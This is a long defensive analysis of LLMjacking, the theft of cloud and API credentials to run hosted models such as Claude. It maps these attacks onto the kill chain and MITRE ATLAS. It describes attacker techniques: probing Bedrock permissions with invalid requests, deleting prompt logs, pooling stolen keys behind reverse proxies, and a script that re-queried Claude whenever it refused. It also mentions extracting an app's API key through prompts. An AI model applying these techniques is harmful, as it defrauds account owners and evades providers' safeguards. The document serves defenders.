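# Kill-chain analysis of attacks on AI services and where unauthorised model use can be stopped

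## What a kill chain is and how it is applied to AI services

A kill chain describes an attack as a sequence of stages, each of which the attacker must complete to reach the goal. The phrase comes from military targeting, and computer security specialists borrowed it around 2010 to plan defences. If an intruder has to get through every stage, a defender can lay the stages out in order, find the ones where the intruder is visible or weak, and stop the attack there, which is called an interruption.

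Kill-chain analysis can also be applied to attacks on AI services. An AI service is a model that people use over a network, whether it is offered by its developer, a cloud company or an organisation with its own servers. The provider runs the service and can see and block requests to it. Unauthorised model use means running a model without the permission of the provider, or of the customer who pays for it. People often do this because large models are expensive to run, or because providers refuse some customers and some uses. Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for running language models at someone else's expense, with stolen credentials or through exposed servers.

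### How a program reaches a hosted model

A customer first opens an account with the provider and adds a payment method. The provider then issues an API key, a secret string that lets a program use the service. The program sends its requests to an endpoint, a network address where the provider's servers receive them. Each request contains the key, the name of a model and the text for the model to process. The servers check the key, run the model, return the output and add the cost to the customer's bill. Unless the customer or the provider has set further limits, anyone who has the key can send requests from anywhere.

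Cloud companies add a layer of permissions. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, offers models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. Each person, program or server in a customer's account has a policy listing the actions it can take, which may include running a model. Braintrust's *Bedrock authorization errors with regional access*, a support page from a software company, explains that requests to Anthropic's Claude models fail when the calling account's policy lacks permission to invoke models in the region concerned. A credential that an employee created for a different job will also run models if its policy allows it, and a thief may discover this before the owner does.

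Customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 or its successors on Bedrock must also change a setting to let AWS store their requests and have staff review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Otherwise, requests return an error. AWS built the setting to give customers control over their data, but it can also stop a thief whose stolen credential does not allow them to change it. An administrator can forbid the change across a whole organisation.

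The customer and the provider can see very different things along this route. The customer sees the bill and, if logging is switched on, a log of activity. AWS's *Data protection* makes customers responsible for the security configuration of the services they use, and recommends that they protect their credentials and set up logging. The provider sees the key, source network address, model and volume of each request as it arrives, and may look at the content as well. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allows AWS to run automated checks for breaches of its terms and, in limited circumstances, to store or review inputs and outputs.

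How much of that content AWS keeps depends on the model. It keeps requests to the Claude Fable 5 family for up to 30 days. For the older Claude Opus 4.8 it keeps nothing, whatever setting the customer chooses, so an investigator would have to rely on the customer's own records to find out what a thief asked that model to do.

A model's developer may be unable to see any of the requests sent to the model. AWS copies each model into accounts that only AWS staff operate, and developers have no access to the logs, prompts or outputs. If a thief runs Claude with a stolen AWS credential, AWS is the provider and Anthropic cannot see the requests. When Anthropic sells access directly, it is both developer and provider. When an organisation runs an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own servers, no outside company can see the requests.

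A gateway is a legitimate intermediary: software that holds an organisation's keys and routes its requests to several models. Staff connect to the gateway, which attaches the right key to each request, so the provider sees a single customer even if hundreds of people use it. An attacker who breaks into the gateway gets all the keys.

In the context of stolen access, a reverse proxy is a server that passes users' requests to a model and hides which credentials are used to pay for them. (Network engineers also use the term for a harmless device that spreads traffic over several machines.) A reseller of stolen access can put one between the buyers and the keys. The buyers then never learn whose account they are using, and the provider sees traffic from the proxy's address on the victim's account. A reverse proxy does much the same job as a gateway, so a provider cannot always tell from the traffic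 alone which one it is serving.

### The seven stages

American military doctrine describes an attack on an enemy target in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The steps are called a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns* (2011), Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin used the same idea to describe an enemy's attack, so that the defender could interrupt it.

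They were concerned with well-funded groups that return to the same victim for years to steal industrial or military secrets. They argued that the usual way of handling incidents rests on two assumptions that are wrong for such groups: that the response starts after the break-in, and that a fixable flaw caused the break-in. They proposed dividing an attack into seven stages and gave examples of defences for each.

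| Stage | What the attacker does | Examples of defences |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets, for instance from conference websites and mailing lists | Analysis of website visits, firewall rules |
| Weaponization | Combines a remote-control program with an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in one file | Network sensors that detect or block the result |
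| Delivery | Sends the file by email, website or USB stick | Alert users, web filters, virus scanning in transit, queuing |
| Exploitation | Gets the code to run on the victim's machine | Sensors on the machine, patches, memory protection |
| Installation | Leaves a backdoor so as to be able to return | Sensors, confinement of programs, antivirus software |
| Command and control | Directs the machine from a server elsewhere | Network sensors, firewall rules, slowed or redirected connections |
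| Actions on objectives | Copies data out, alters it, or moves on to other machines | Audit logs, traffic limits, honeypots |

A honeypot is a system or key that a defender exposes on purpose to record what attackers do with it.

In the paper, these defences sit in a grid, with the stages down the side and six actions from military doctrine across the top: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for example, a sensor on the machine can detect the exploit, a patch can deny it, and memory protection can disrupt it once it has started. The grid is meant to expose gaps, and only 22 of its 42 cells have an entry. The "destroy" column is empty, presumably because a company has no lawful way to wreck an attacker's equipment. For the last stage, the grid lists ways to detect, slow down and deceive the intruder, but has no entry under "deny".

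The paper's best-known claim is that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". Hutchins and colleagues still wanted defences at as many stages as possible, though readers often take the claim as permission to rely on one good defence. The argument for multiple defences was economic. Building everything afresh for each attack is too expensive, so an attacker who keeps coming back will reuse some server, file or habit that defenders can recognise. The paper calls these traces indicators and sorts them into single facts such as an address, computed values such as the fingerprint of a file, and patterns of behaviour that combine the two.

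Defenders should therefore study failed attacks too. A defender who blocks a malicious email should still analyse the attachment to learn which exploit and backdoor it contained, since the next copy may arrive by a route that nobody is watching. When an attack is discovered late, the analyst works backwards to reconstruct how it was delivered, which defenders need to know to block the same delivery in future.

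Descriptions of the kill chain differ on how strictly the stages follow one another. SANS's *Security Intelligence*, an earlier post by one of the paper's authors on the site of a security training organisation, describes six stages. Some may run in parallel, and the early ones can occur in a different order. The post uses the model to establish how far an attacker has got and how much damage is associated with that progress.

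### Three emails in March 2009

The evidence in the 2011 paper is a single case from Lockheed Martin's network. On 3 March 2009, the company's response team found a suspicious attachment in an email about a conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The sender had used the name of a real employee of the institute. The message went to only five people, all of whom had received similar mail before.

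The attached PDF exploited a flaw in Adobe's software that Adobe had acknowledged two weeks earlier and would not patch for another week. Hidden in it were a backdoor installer, encrypted with a very simple cipher, and a harmless document for the victim to look at. The harmless document was identical to one on the institute's website, so the analysts could tell that the attacker had been doing research there. They also recovered the address of the server that the backdoor would have contacted.

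A second email came the next day from a different network address, with a different subject, recipients and attachment name. The sending account, cipher and key, exploit and installer were the same. The defenders blocked the email using what they had learned the day before, and added the new network address to their list.

The third attempt, on 23 March, came from a new sender, went to new recipients and carried a PowerPoint file about celebrities without makeup. It used a flaw that neither Microsoft nor any defender knew of. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and patched it on 12 May. No defence aimed at the exploit itself could have been ready. But the attacker had connected to the webmail service from the same address as on 4 March, used the same cipher with a different key, and packed the same installer and the same backdoor, which reported to the same server. Lockheed Martin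 stopped the email at delivery. The attacker did not get as far as acting on the objective in any of the three attempts.

This case is good evidence that studying failed attacks is valuable. It is weaker evidence that one defence is enough, since by the third email the defenders could recognise the attacker at four stages. Hutchins and colleagues also chose the case to illustrate their method, and it could not include an intrusion that Lockheed Martin never noticed. The attacker also made detection easier by keeping the same backdoor and server for three weeks. Hutchins and colleagues partly acknowledge this limitation when they say their approach forces an attacker to avoid every known indicator, because those indicators would not help defenders recognise an attacker who made that effort.

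### Fitting the stages to an AI service

Much of the table above does not apply when the attacker holds a working API key. There is no file to weaponise and no backdoor to install, and the service works as designed. The attacker finds a credential or an exposed server, tests whether it works and which models it reaches, and sends requests. The attacker may then resell access, and the victim is billed for the usage. If the attacker got the credential by breaking into a server, the older stages describe the break-in adequately.

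Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* describes the kill chain as identifying what adversaries "must complete" to achieve their objective. Whether a stage meets that test depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who wants to use an AI model personally doesn't need to resell it. Shutting down a reseller therefore ends the reseller's business, but a person who still holds the key can keep using the model.

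No single defender sees this whole chain. Lockheed Martin's analysts could examine the email, the office computer and the outgoing traffic because all three belonged to one company. When a key is stolen, the thief takes it from the customer's systems or from a public website where an employee left it by mistake, and the provider can't see either. The thief then misuses the key on the provider's machines, and the customer may not notice until the bill comes.

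The last stage of the kill chain is much easier to interrupt than it was in 2009. Whereas a thief who has copied blueprints already has all of them, a stolen key to an AI service gives access one request at a time, through servers the provider controls. The provider can therefore refuse further requests, which fills the "deny" cell that Lockheed Martin left empty, but it cannot take back the answers it has already given. The number and purpose of the requests that got through before the refusal are a fair measure of how late the interruption came.

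Other attacks on AI need a kill chain with different stages. For example, researchers have drawn up a "promptware kill chain" for prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where a model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions.

### ATT&CK and ATLAS

The seven stages are too coarse to record an attacker's actions in detail, so most analysts use catalogues kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE began one of these, ATT&CK, in 2013 for a project on detecting intruders already inside Windows networks, and has since extended it to cloud systems, mobile devices and industrial equipment.

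In MITRE's catalogue, a tactic is the attacker's aim at a given step, and a technique is the way the attacker pursues it. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of obtaining credentials as a tactic and copying them out of a computer's memory as a technique. A procedure is one particular attacker's way of carrying out a technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks in the 13 October 2026 version.

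ATLAS is MITRE's companion catalogue to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK and bases it on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by security teams. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a move to monthly releases. ATLAS had 15 tactics in September 2025 and has 16 in the July 2026 release (MITRE, *ATLAS*, 2026). In column order, they are: Reconnaissance, Resource Development, Initial Access, AI Model Access, Execution, Persistence, Privilege Escalation, Defense Evasion, Credential Access, Discovery, Lateral Movement, Collection, AI Attack Staging, Command and Control, Exfiltration and Impact.

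Fourteen of these have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Attack Staging and AI Model Access. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as poisoning a model or training a stand-in to practise on. AI Model Access includes full knowledge of a model's internals as well as ordinary use of a public service or of a product with a model inside it, so an entry under it does not by itself mean that anyone broke in.

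Lateral Movement, the tactic MITRE added in October 2025, covers an attacker moving from one part of a victim's AI systems to another, for example from a shared notebook to the organisation's model store. Command and Control covers communication with systems the attacker has compromised. MITRE's recorded incidents include SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft's response team found in 2025. It received commands and returned results through OpenAI's API, so its traffic went to a well-known AI company's servers.

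Each technique in ATLAS also has a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in an academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a security team has made it work against a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The labels show how strong the evidence is that a technique works, not how often attackers use it or what stops it. MITRE makes a similar distinction by marking each of its case studies as an Incident or an Exercise.

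Both catalogues are matrices, with tactics as columns and techniques listed under them. MITRE advises against reading ATT&CK's columns from left to right as a chain. The tactics are unordered and may not all occur in one intrusion, because attackers change their aims as they go. The ATLAS case studies, which number each step and record which step leads to which, support this.

One of them concerns MathGPT, a web application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write short programs that solved mathematical problems, and then ran the programs. The actor began as an ordinary user of the site, which counts as AI Model Access (column 4), then tried test prompts (Execution, column 5) and refined them (AI Attack Staging, column 13). MITRE records Initial Access (column 3) only after these steps, when the tests had shown a way into the machine behind the site. The actor then got the application to reveal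 its own API key, which could be used to exhaust the owner's budget and run up further charges. The attacker got in through the model, whereas a strict chain would require getting in before reaching the model.

A second case concerns Ray, software that spreads AI computation over many machines. Some organisations had left their Ray control panels open to the internet. MITRE's account lists Initial Access twice, first when an attacker submits jobs to an open cluster, and again when credentials found there would let the attacker replace the victim's published models with tampered ones. The second instance comes after the attacker has collected data and sent it out, so a list of stages that occur once, in order, cannot represent the attack.

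The matrix and the chain therefore serve different purposes. *Adversary Models*, a Portland State University course page, has students use the kill chain to describe how an attack progresses and ATT&CK to label each action. Attack Flow, a tool from MITRE's own Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), turns the evidence from an incident into connected sequences, according to CTID's *Blog Posts*.

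A matrix without those connections can mislead about danger, as Anthropic found when it mapped 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity onto ATT&CK. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled only about 20. A state-sponsored espionage operation that the company disrupted in November 2025 used 30 techniques, similar to the number used by many actors it rated as medium risk, yet the operation got the maximum risk score of 100. The attackers had set up the model to carry out one stage after another with little human input, and ATT&CK had no entry for that. The scale is Anthropic's own, so the mismatch partly reflects what the company decided to count. MITRE has since added techniques that involve AI to the October 2026 version of ATT&CK.

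### The arithmetic of breaking one stage

Invented figures are enough to test the claim that one mitigation breaks the chain. Suppose an attack has seven stages, and the attacker gets through each with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

0.7⁷ ≈ 0.082,

or about 8%. That looks comfortable for the defender. But attackers try again, and the chance that at least one of 30 attempts succeeds is

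1 − (1 − 0.082)³⁰ ≈ 0.92.

If the defender improves one stage so that the attacker gets through it only one time in twenty, a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.7⁶ × 0.05, about 0.6%, and at least one of 30 attempts succeeds with probability 16%. The attacker would need about 437 attempts to get back to 92%. This one defence greatly reduces the attacker's chances, but it does not "break" the chain, because only a defence that never fails would reduce them to zero. If the defender brings a second stage down to 0.05 as well, the chance of at least one success in 30 attempts falls to about 1%. These figures support the layered defence that Hutchins and colleagues recommended.

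These results are the same whichever stage the defender improves, because the probabilities are multiplied together and their order does not affect the product. The common advice to stop attacks early is justified instead by the harm that attackers do along the way.

Of the same 30 attempts, an average of 1.5 get past the first stage if the strong defence is there, and about 0.4 result in a backdoor being installed, which is the fifth stage. If the strong defence is at the last stage, about five attempts result in a backdoor, and three or four reach the final defence. The attacker's chance of success is 16% in both cases, but in the second the defender has several compromised machines to clean up. Placing the strong defence first loses this advantage when the earlier stages do no damage, for example when someone collects keys but never uses them.

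Early stages can also be harder to defend. The SANS post warns that reconnaissance is often indistinguishable from normal activity, and a defender who cannot tell them apart will not reduce the attacker's chance of success at that stage to 0.05. Money may be better spent on a somewhat later stage, where the attacker is easier to detect.

All of this assumes independence, which real attackers violate in several ways, including by differing in skill. Suppose half of the 30 attempts come from experts who pass each stage with probability 0.9, and half from beginners who pass with probability 0.5. The average probability of passing a stage is still 0.7, but the average chance that an attempt succeeds rises from 8% to 24%, because an expert who gets through one stage will probably get through the next. At least one of the 30 attempts is then almost certain to succeed, and a strong defence at one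 stage lowers that chance to 34%, about twice the earlier figure.

Repeated attempts also affect one another. In March 2009 this helped the defender, because Lockheed Martin used what it learned from the first email to catch the third. It can also help the attacker, when a failure undoes only the last step. For example, someone whose request is refused still has the stolen API key. If the strong defence is at the final stage and the attacker can try that stage 30 times without starting again, the chance of getting through at least once is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, compared with 16% in the simple model. Revoking the key forces the attacker to start again.

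## Cloud credentials stolen from a web server and used to reach Claude, 2024

In May 2024, the cloud security software company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking to describe thieves trying to run Anthropic's Claude models through someone else's cloud account. Sysdig modelled the name on cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

The attack began on a web server running an old version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. Brucato (2024), in *LLMjacking*, reports that the attackers exploited a flaw known since 2021 and copied cloud credentials from the server. They used these to enter an AWS account, where they tried to reach Claude 2 and Claude 3 through Bedrock, so the requests went to AWS and not to Anthropic.

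Sysdig's researchers also found the attackers' testing script. It could check credentials for ten AI services, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, so the attackers were probably not looking for Claude in particular.

The script referred to OAI Reverse Proxy, a free program for sharing keys through a reverse proxy, and some requests made with the stolen credentials carried its signature. Brucato concluded that the attackers meant to sell access to other criminals. The evidence that they meant to sell it is indirect, because a group of friends could run the same program, and the working proxy pictured in the report had no known link to this attack.

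### Testing a credential without running the model

The attackers first checked which models the credentials could run by sending Bedrock a deliberately invalid request. If the credentials had lacked permission, AWS would have refused the request for that reason. Instead, AWS replied that a setting was out of range, so the attackers knew that they had permission and that the model was switched on. There was no output and no unusual charge for the owner to notice, because the model never ran.

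The attackers also looked up how the account recorded its use of models. CloudTrail, AWS's general activity log, records who called which model and when, but not the text. Prompts and answers go in a separate log, which customers have to switch on. According to Brucato, the proxy program's makers say that, for "privacy", it will not use an AWS key if prompt logging is enabled. Prompt logging may therefore deter some thieves as well as record what they do.

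The owner could have noticed the attackers at this point. Sysdig published a detection rule that raises an alert when a request to run a model fails in this way. A programmer who mistypes a setting causes the same error, so the rule is most useful in accounts that rarely run models. If someone at an unfamiliar address also reads the logging settings, the error is unlikely to be innocent. Revoking the credentials then would have stopped the attack before the model answered any questions.

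Attackers soon changed their methods. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), published in September, describes three developments:

- Some attackers deleted the prompt-logging settings, where earlier ones had simply avoided accounts that had them.
- Some switched on models that the owner had never enabled. Brucato had already warned in May that the need to request access to a model would only slow attackers down.
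- Within 30 days of AWS announcing a new interface for conversations with models, attackers were using it. Calls through it have a different name in CloudTrail, so an alert that looks only for the old name misses them.

CloudTrail still records the calls after an attacker deletes the prompt-logging settings, and it also records the deletion. That deletion is a better warning sign than a failed request, because owners seldom turn off their own logs.

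### The seven steps of the ATLAS entry

MITRE added the case to ATLAS in April 2025 as AML.CS0030 and classifies it as a real incident. The table lists the entry's seven steps and a possible way to interrupt each one.

| Step and tactic | What the attackers did | Available interruption | What it would have left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial Access | Exploited the flaw in Laravel | Patch the server | The credentials stay on the server, for anyone who finds another way in |
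| 2. Credential Access | Found cloud credentials on the server | Keep credentials in a protected store, or use ones that soon expire | The attackers still control the web server |
| 3. Privilege Escalation | Entered the cloud account with the credentials | Narrow the credentials' permissions so that they cannot run models | The attackers can do whatever else the credentials allow |
| 4. Resource Development | Obtained a program that tests keys in bulk | None that the victim can carry out | The whole attack continues |
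| 5. Discovery | Tested access to models and checked the logging settings | Alert on failed calls and on calls that read the settings, then revoke the credentials | The server is still open, and the attackers keep any other credentials they took |
| 6. Resource Development | Put a reverse proxy in front of the stolen access | The provider blocks requests that carry the proxy's signature | The credentials still work with other software |
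| 7. Impact | Ran up costs for the owner | Quotas and spending alerts | The attackers can use the model up to the limit |

Brucato recommends the interruptions at steps 1, 2, 3 and 5. Patching comes earliest and would have stopped this attack, but it closes only one route to the credentials. Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) names software packages in public repositories as another common source. A company that patches every server can still have a key stolen if a programmer publishes it by mistake. Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a credential from either source.

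Security organisations disagree about how much restricting permissions helps. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), the ATT&CK page on hijacked cloud services, says that preventive controls cannot easily mitigate the technique because it abuses features that work as designed. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, its page on misuse of Bedrock, gives a sample policy restricting use of a model and recommends regular reviews to find excessive permissions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1496.004 Cloud Service Hijacking* also lists authorisation controls as a mitigation.

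Who is right depends on what the credential is for. MITRE's warning applies if a website has a chatbot that runs on Claude, because the website's credential must be able to run Claude and a thief who holds it can make the same calls. But if the credential exists only to store customers' photographs, its owner can remove the permission to run models without losing anything.

Steps 4 and 6 were optional, so they are not stages in the kill-chain sense. The attackers could have tested the credentials by hand and used Claude themselves without a proxy. Interrupting either step would have made it harder to handle many keys or serve many buyers, but would not have protected the account. Both steps also took place outside the victim's systems, where the victim could not observe them.

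ATLAS lists few ways to interrupt this attack. The seven steps use six techniques, because obtaining software appears twice, and MITRE lists mitigations for only one of them, the use of valid accounts. For that technique, it advises organisations to authenticate users of their AI services and to monitor queries for misuse of valid credentials. A defender who planned from this entry alone would miss the two earliest chances to stop the attack, which are patching and safe storage of credentials. ATLAS may leave these out because they are ordinary security measures and it is devoted to AI.

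### What the entry leaves out

The entry goes straight from setting up the proxy to the financial harm. It has no step under AI Model Access, the ATLAS tactic that includes ordinary use of a hosted model, even though the attackers broke in to gain access to a model.

This omission matters because MITRE attaches its mitigations to techniques. MITRE recommends logging how people use a model for the ATLAS technique of reaching it through its API, and query limits and spending budgets for the technique of running up a victim's costs. The entry uses neither technique, so it does not lead readers to those defences.

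MITRE files the final step under Financial Harm. Its description mentions that criminals could get covert access to models, but it classifies only the financial loss. Two thieves who ran up the same bill would have identical entries, even if one used Claude to write malicious software and the other used it to write stories. However, MITRE notes that the entry covers only Sysdig's first report, which contained little about how anyone used the models.

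In its September report, Sysdig said it had recorded more than 85,000 requests from attackers to Bedrock over several months. Nearly all of these were prompts for a model to generate something, and about 95% of the prompts were for role-play, in which the model plays a character. Most of the role-play was sexual. Sysdig traced one set of prompts to a student at a Russian university, who was using Claude for a degree project on a chatbot that would show students their timetables and grades. The stolen credential let the student get around Amazon's restrictions on access from Russia. Another user had a model write a program that queried Claude 3 Opus continuously, saved the answers and tried again whenever the model refused.

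These findings come only from attackers who had not checked whether AWS was recording their prompts. Careful attackers avoided accounts where recording was on, or turned it off, and people with a serious crime to hide have the most reason to be careful. The 95% figure may therefore overstate how much of the misuse harmed only the account's owner.

The volume of requests also gives an owner little time to react. About 61,000 of the requests came within three hours on 11 July 2024, or roughly 340 a minute. If an owner had received an alert at the start and taken an hour to revoke the credentials, about 20,000 requests would have gone through.

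### The estimate of $46,000 a day

The best-known figure from the case is that an attack of this kind could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. Brucato calculated it from AWS's prices and limits. Claude 2 then cost $0.008 per 1,000 tokens of input and $0.024 per 1,000 tokens of output, a token being a word or part of one. The average is $0.016. AWS's initial quota was 500,000 tokens a minute, and Brucato assumed that attackers would use all of it, day and night, in four of AWS's regions:

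500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day.

This is a worst case under the default quota, and Brucato reports no actual bill from the attack. The result also depends on an even mix of input and output. At the same quota, a day of only input would cost $23,040 and a day of only output $69,120.

Under this formula, the cost rises in proportion to the quota and the number of regions, so a customer who works in one region and blocks the other three cuts the worst case to $11,520. A quota limits the cost, but attackers who use all of it leave the owner unable to run the model for legitimate work.

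By September 2024, Sysdig had raised its estimate to over $100,000 a day for newer models such as Claude 3 Opus. *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*, an article on the security news site Dark Reading, describes an actual loss. A man who used AWS mainly for email, at about $2 a month, woke to find that his bill had reached $730 in two or three hours. He had switched on spending alerts, which AWS leaves off by default, and he shut the account down almost immediately. But AWS's cost figures lagged behind actual usage, and the total for about half a day was between $10,000 and $20,000. AWS eventually bailed him out.

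That loss works out to $20,000 to $40,000 a day, so Brucato's worst case was plausible. The spending alert probably saved the man from a larger bill, but it came only after thousands of dollars' worth of model use. Nobody established how the thief got the man's credentials. If he used them only for email, a permission setting could have prevented the whole loss.

### What happens when thieves pool their keys

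In its 2025 report, Sysdig described more than 20 proxies running the same kind of software as in the first case. One of them held 55 API keys for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Another held hundreds of keys for OpenAI, Google and Mistral, many of them probably stolen.

The operators of these proxies added new models quickly. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and by the next day the maintainer of one version of the proxy software had added support for it. Dark Reading describes this as attackers having the model a day after release. Sysdig's evidence is a change to the software, which does not show when anyone first used R1 with a stolen key. But an operator who already had working DeepSeek keys would have needed little more than that change to use R1.

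Revoking a stolen key stops the attack on its owner but barely affects a resale business that holds a pool of keys. If the owner of one of 55 DeepSeek keys revokes it, that owner stops paying for the thieves' usage, but the proxy can send the next request through one of the other 54, and its users may notice nothing.

Pooling also makes the theft harder to detect. Dark Reading explains that operators spread requests over many accounts so no single bill attracts attention. A spending alert that would catch one heavy user may never go off if 55 owners each pay for a small share.

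Suppose, as an illustration, that an operator obtains 55 new keys a week and each works for a week before someone revokes it. The operator's pool of stolen keys then stays at about 55. If owners and providers cut the average life of a stolen key to one day, the pool shrinks to about 55 ÷ 7, or eight keys. If only one owner reacts that quickly, the pool loses less than one key on average. Fast revocation therefore protects the individual owner immediately, but it hurts the operator only when most victims do it.

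Sysdig captured the usage figures of a proxy that sold 30 days' access for $30. In four and a half days, the proxy had handled 132,651 prompts and 2.2 billion tokens, which Sysdig valued at almost $50,000. At that rate, an operator who paid for the models would need more than 10,000 subscribers to break even.

This proxy listed 32 OpenAI keys, two Google keys, one AWS key and one Microsoft Azure key. Claude models on AWS accounted for about two-thirds of the tokens, and the OpenAI keys could not run them. If the one AWS key carried all the Claude traffic, its owner could have cut off the proxy's most popular models by revoking it. However, the count comes from a single moment, and the operator may have used and lost other AWS keys earlier in the period.

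A provider is better placed than any one customer to act against a pool. DeepSeek, for example, could have looked for a single server sending requests with keys from dozens of unrelated customers, which is suspicious because a legitimate gateway normally uses one organisation's keys. It could then have revoked all 55 keys at once. An operator can make this harder by sending requests from several addresses. Each provider also sees only the keys to its own service, so a proxy with keys from four companies can keep running after one of them revokes its keys.

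## Keys and servers exposed to the internet: how quickly attackers use them

To measure how quickly attackers respond, security researchers publish keys or open servers on purpose and record who accesses them. The first visitors tend to arrive within minutes or hours, but heavy use can begin much later. A company that publishes a key by mistake and misses the first visit may therefore still avoid most of the cost if it revokes the key before heavy use begins.

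### AWS keys published on purpose

*When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the identity security company Permiso, describes the most complete experiment. Since February 2024, Permiso had been seeing thieves run models on its clients' AWS accounts, almost always after a key had leaked on GitHub. None of these clients had switched on prompt logging, so Permiso could not tell what the thieves wanted the models for. To find out, it set up an AWS account with prompt logging on and put a working key in a public GitHub file.

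| Date in 2024 | Days after publication | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 0 | Attackers try the key on Bedrock and other services within minutes. AWS finds the key automatically and emails Permiso |
| 1 August | 37 | AWS finds the key again and quarantines it, but the quarantine does not cover Bedrock |
| 5 August | 41 | One attacker's requests to run models rise into the thousands |
| 6 August | 42 | AWS blocks the misuse of Bedrock |
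| 2 October | 99 | AWS adds Bedrock to the quarantine |

Over two days in August, models answered more than 75,000 requests. Nearly all came from one address in Moldova and were for sexual role-play, and a small share involved the sexual exploitation of children. Permiso concluded that somebody was running a chat service on the stolen access, but could not identify it. Permiso's Ahl told Krebs on Security (2024) that the operator's motive is to collect subscriptions while someone else pays for the prompts.

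AWS blocked the misuse 42 days after the key was published and about 35 hours after the heavy use began. The longer figure is unfair to AWS, which emailed a warning on the first day. Permiso left the key active to watch the misuse. An ordinary owner who read the email and revoked the key that day would have prevented practically all of the 75,000 requests. By August there was much less time to react. If the requests were spread evenly over the 35 hours, each hour's delay let through about 2,100 more.

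The attackers were also detectable before the heavy use began. To switch on models the account had not enabled, they had to submit a form describing the organisation and its reasons for wanting access. They did this with a long-lived key, the kind that programs use, by calling functions AWS built for people using its website. Permiso says legitimate programs rarely do that, so an alert on calls made this way would produce few false alarms and could fire before a model answered any prompts.

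Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a similar experiment by Entro, a company that protects the credentials programs use. Entro published working AWS keys on GitHub, on the text-sharing site Pastebin and in programmers' forums on Reddit. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the fastest. One attacker looked up how much the account was spending, probably to judge what it was worth. Another asked nine times in a row which models were available. Attackers then made hundreds of attempts to run models, all of which failed because Entro had not given the keys permission to do so, which supports the advice to narrow permissions.

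Cabra believes that people as well as scripts tried the keys, because some requests were labelled as coming from a web browser. This is weak evidence, because a script can attach any label to its requests, and Permiso found attackers using scripts to call functions that normally only a browser would call. Cabra does not say how many keys Entro published or how AWS responded, so the only measurement of AWS's response time comes from Permiso's single key.

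In its reply to Permiso, AWS advised customers to replace long-lived keys with temporary credentials. A credential that expires after an hour would still have worked when attackers first tried Entro's exposed keys, but it would have expired almost 41 days before the heavy use of Permiso's account began.

### What the quarantine blocks

AWS searches public GitHub files for its customers' keys. When it suspects that a key has leaked, it can attach a quarantine policy to the user the key belongs to. The policy blocks a list of actions, even if the user has permission to perform them, but the key stays valid for everything else. AWS (2024) describes the aim as limiting unauthorised charges without affecting resources the customer already has, and tells customers not to remove the policy themselves.

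Until October 2024 the list did not cover Bedrock, although thieves had been using leaked keys there for months. In *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy*, Clark (2024) counted about 29 new actions in the October update, five of them for Bedrock. Those five cover running a model (with the answer delivered whole or piece by piece), starting a batch of requests, accepting a model's terms and switching a model on. If AWS had made this change before 1 August, the quarantine would have stopped the thief in Permiso's experiment four days before the heavy use.

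The version that AWS last edited in March 2026 forbids the same five Bedrock actions. It also forbids creating new users and keys, so a thief can't use a quarantined key to make a replacement. But the policy applies only to the user it is attached to. If the thief created a second user before AWS acted, the owner has to find and remove that user separately.

Quarantine can also disrupt the owner's services, because the blocked actions now include reading stored files as well as running models. A website that uses the leaked key for its chatbot will lose the chatbot and may lose its pictures. This may be why AWS emailed Permiso on the first day but imposed the quarantine only later, though AWS has not said so.

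The main weakness is that AWS applies no restriction until it suspects the key, as Clark points out. The attackers in the 2024 Laravel case copied credentials from a company's own server, so there was no public file for AWS to find.

Keys can also stay public for a long time if they leak somewhere that scanners do not search well. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) examined the code that websites run in visitors' browsers and found 1,748 valid keys for 14 services, including cloud platforms and payment companies. The keys had been exposed for 12 months on average. This figure overstates how long a typical leaked key survives, because a survey is far more likely to find a key that stays live for a year than one revoked within an hour. Even so, automatic detection clearly misses many keys.

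By contrast, Fishbein (2026), in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, found 647 keys for AI services in files that people had uploaded to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software, but about 99.5% of the keys no longer worked. The three that still worked were all Gemini keys in recently uploaded Android apps. Fishbein suspects that providers search VirusTotal and revoke any keys they find. That is plausible, but many of the files were old, and their keys may have expired or been replaced for other reasons.

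### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

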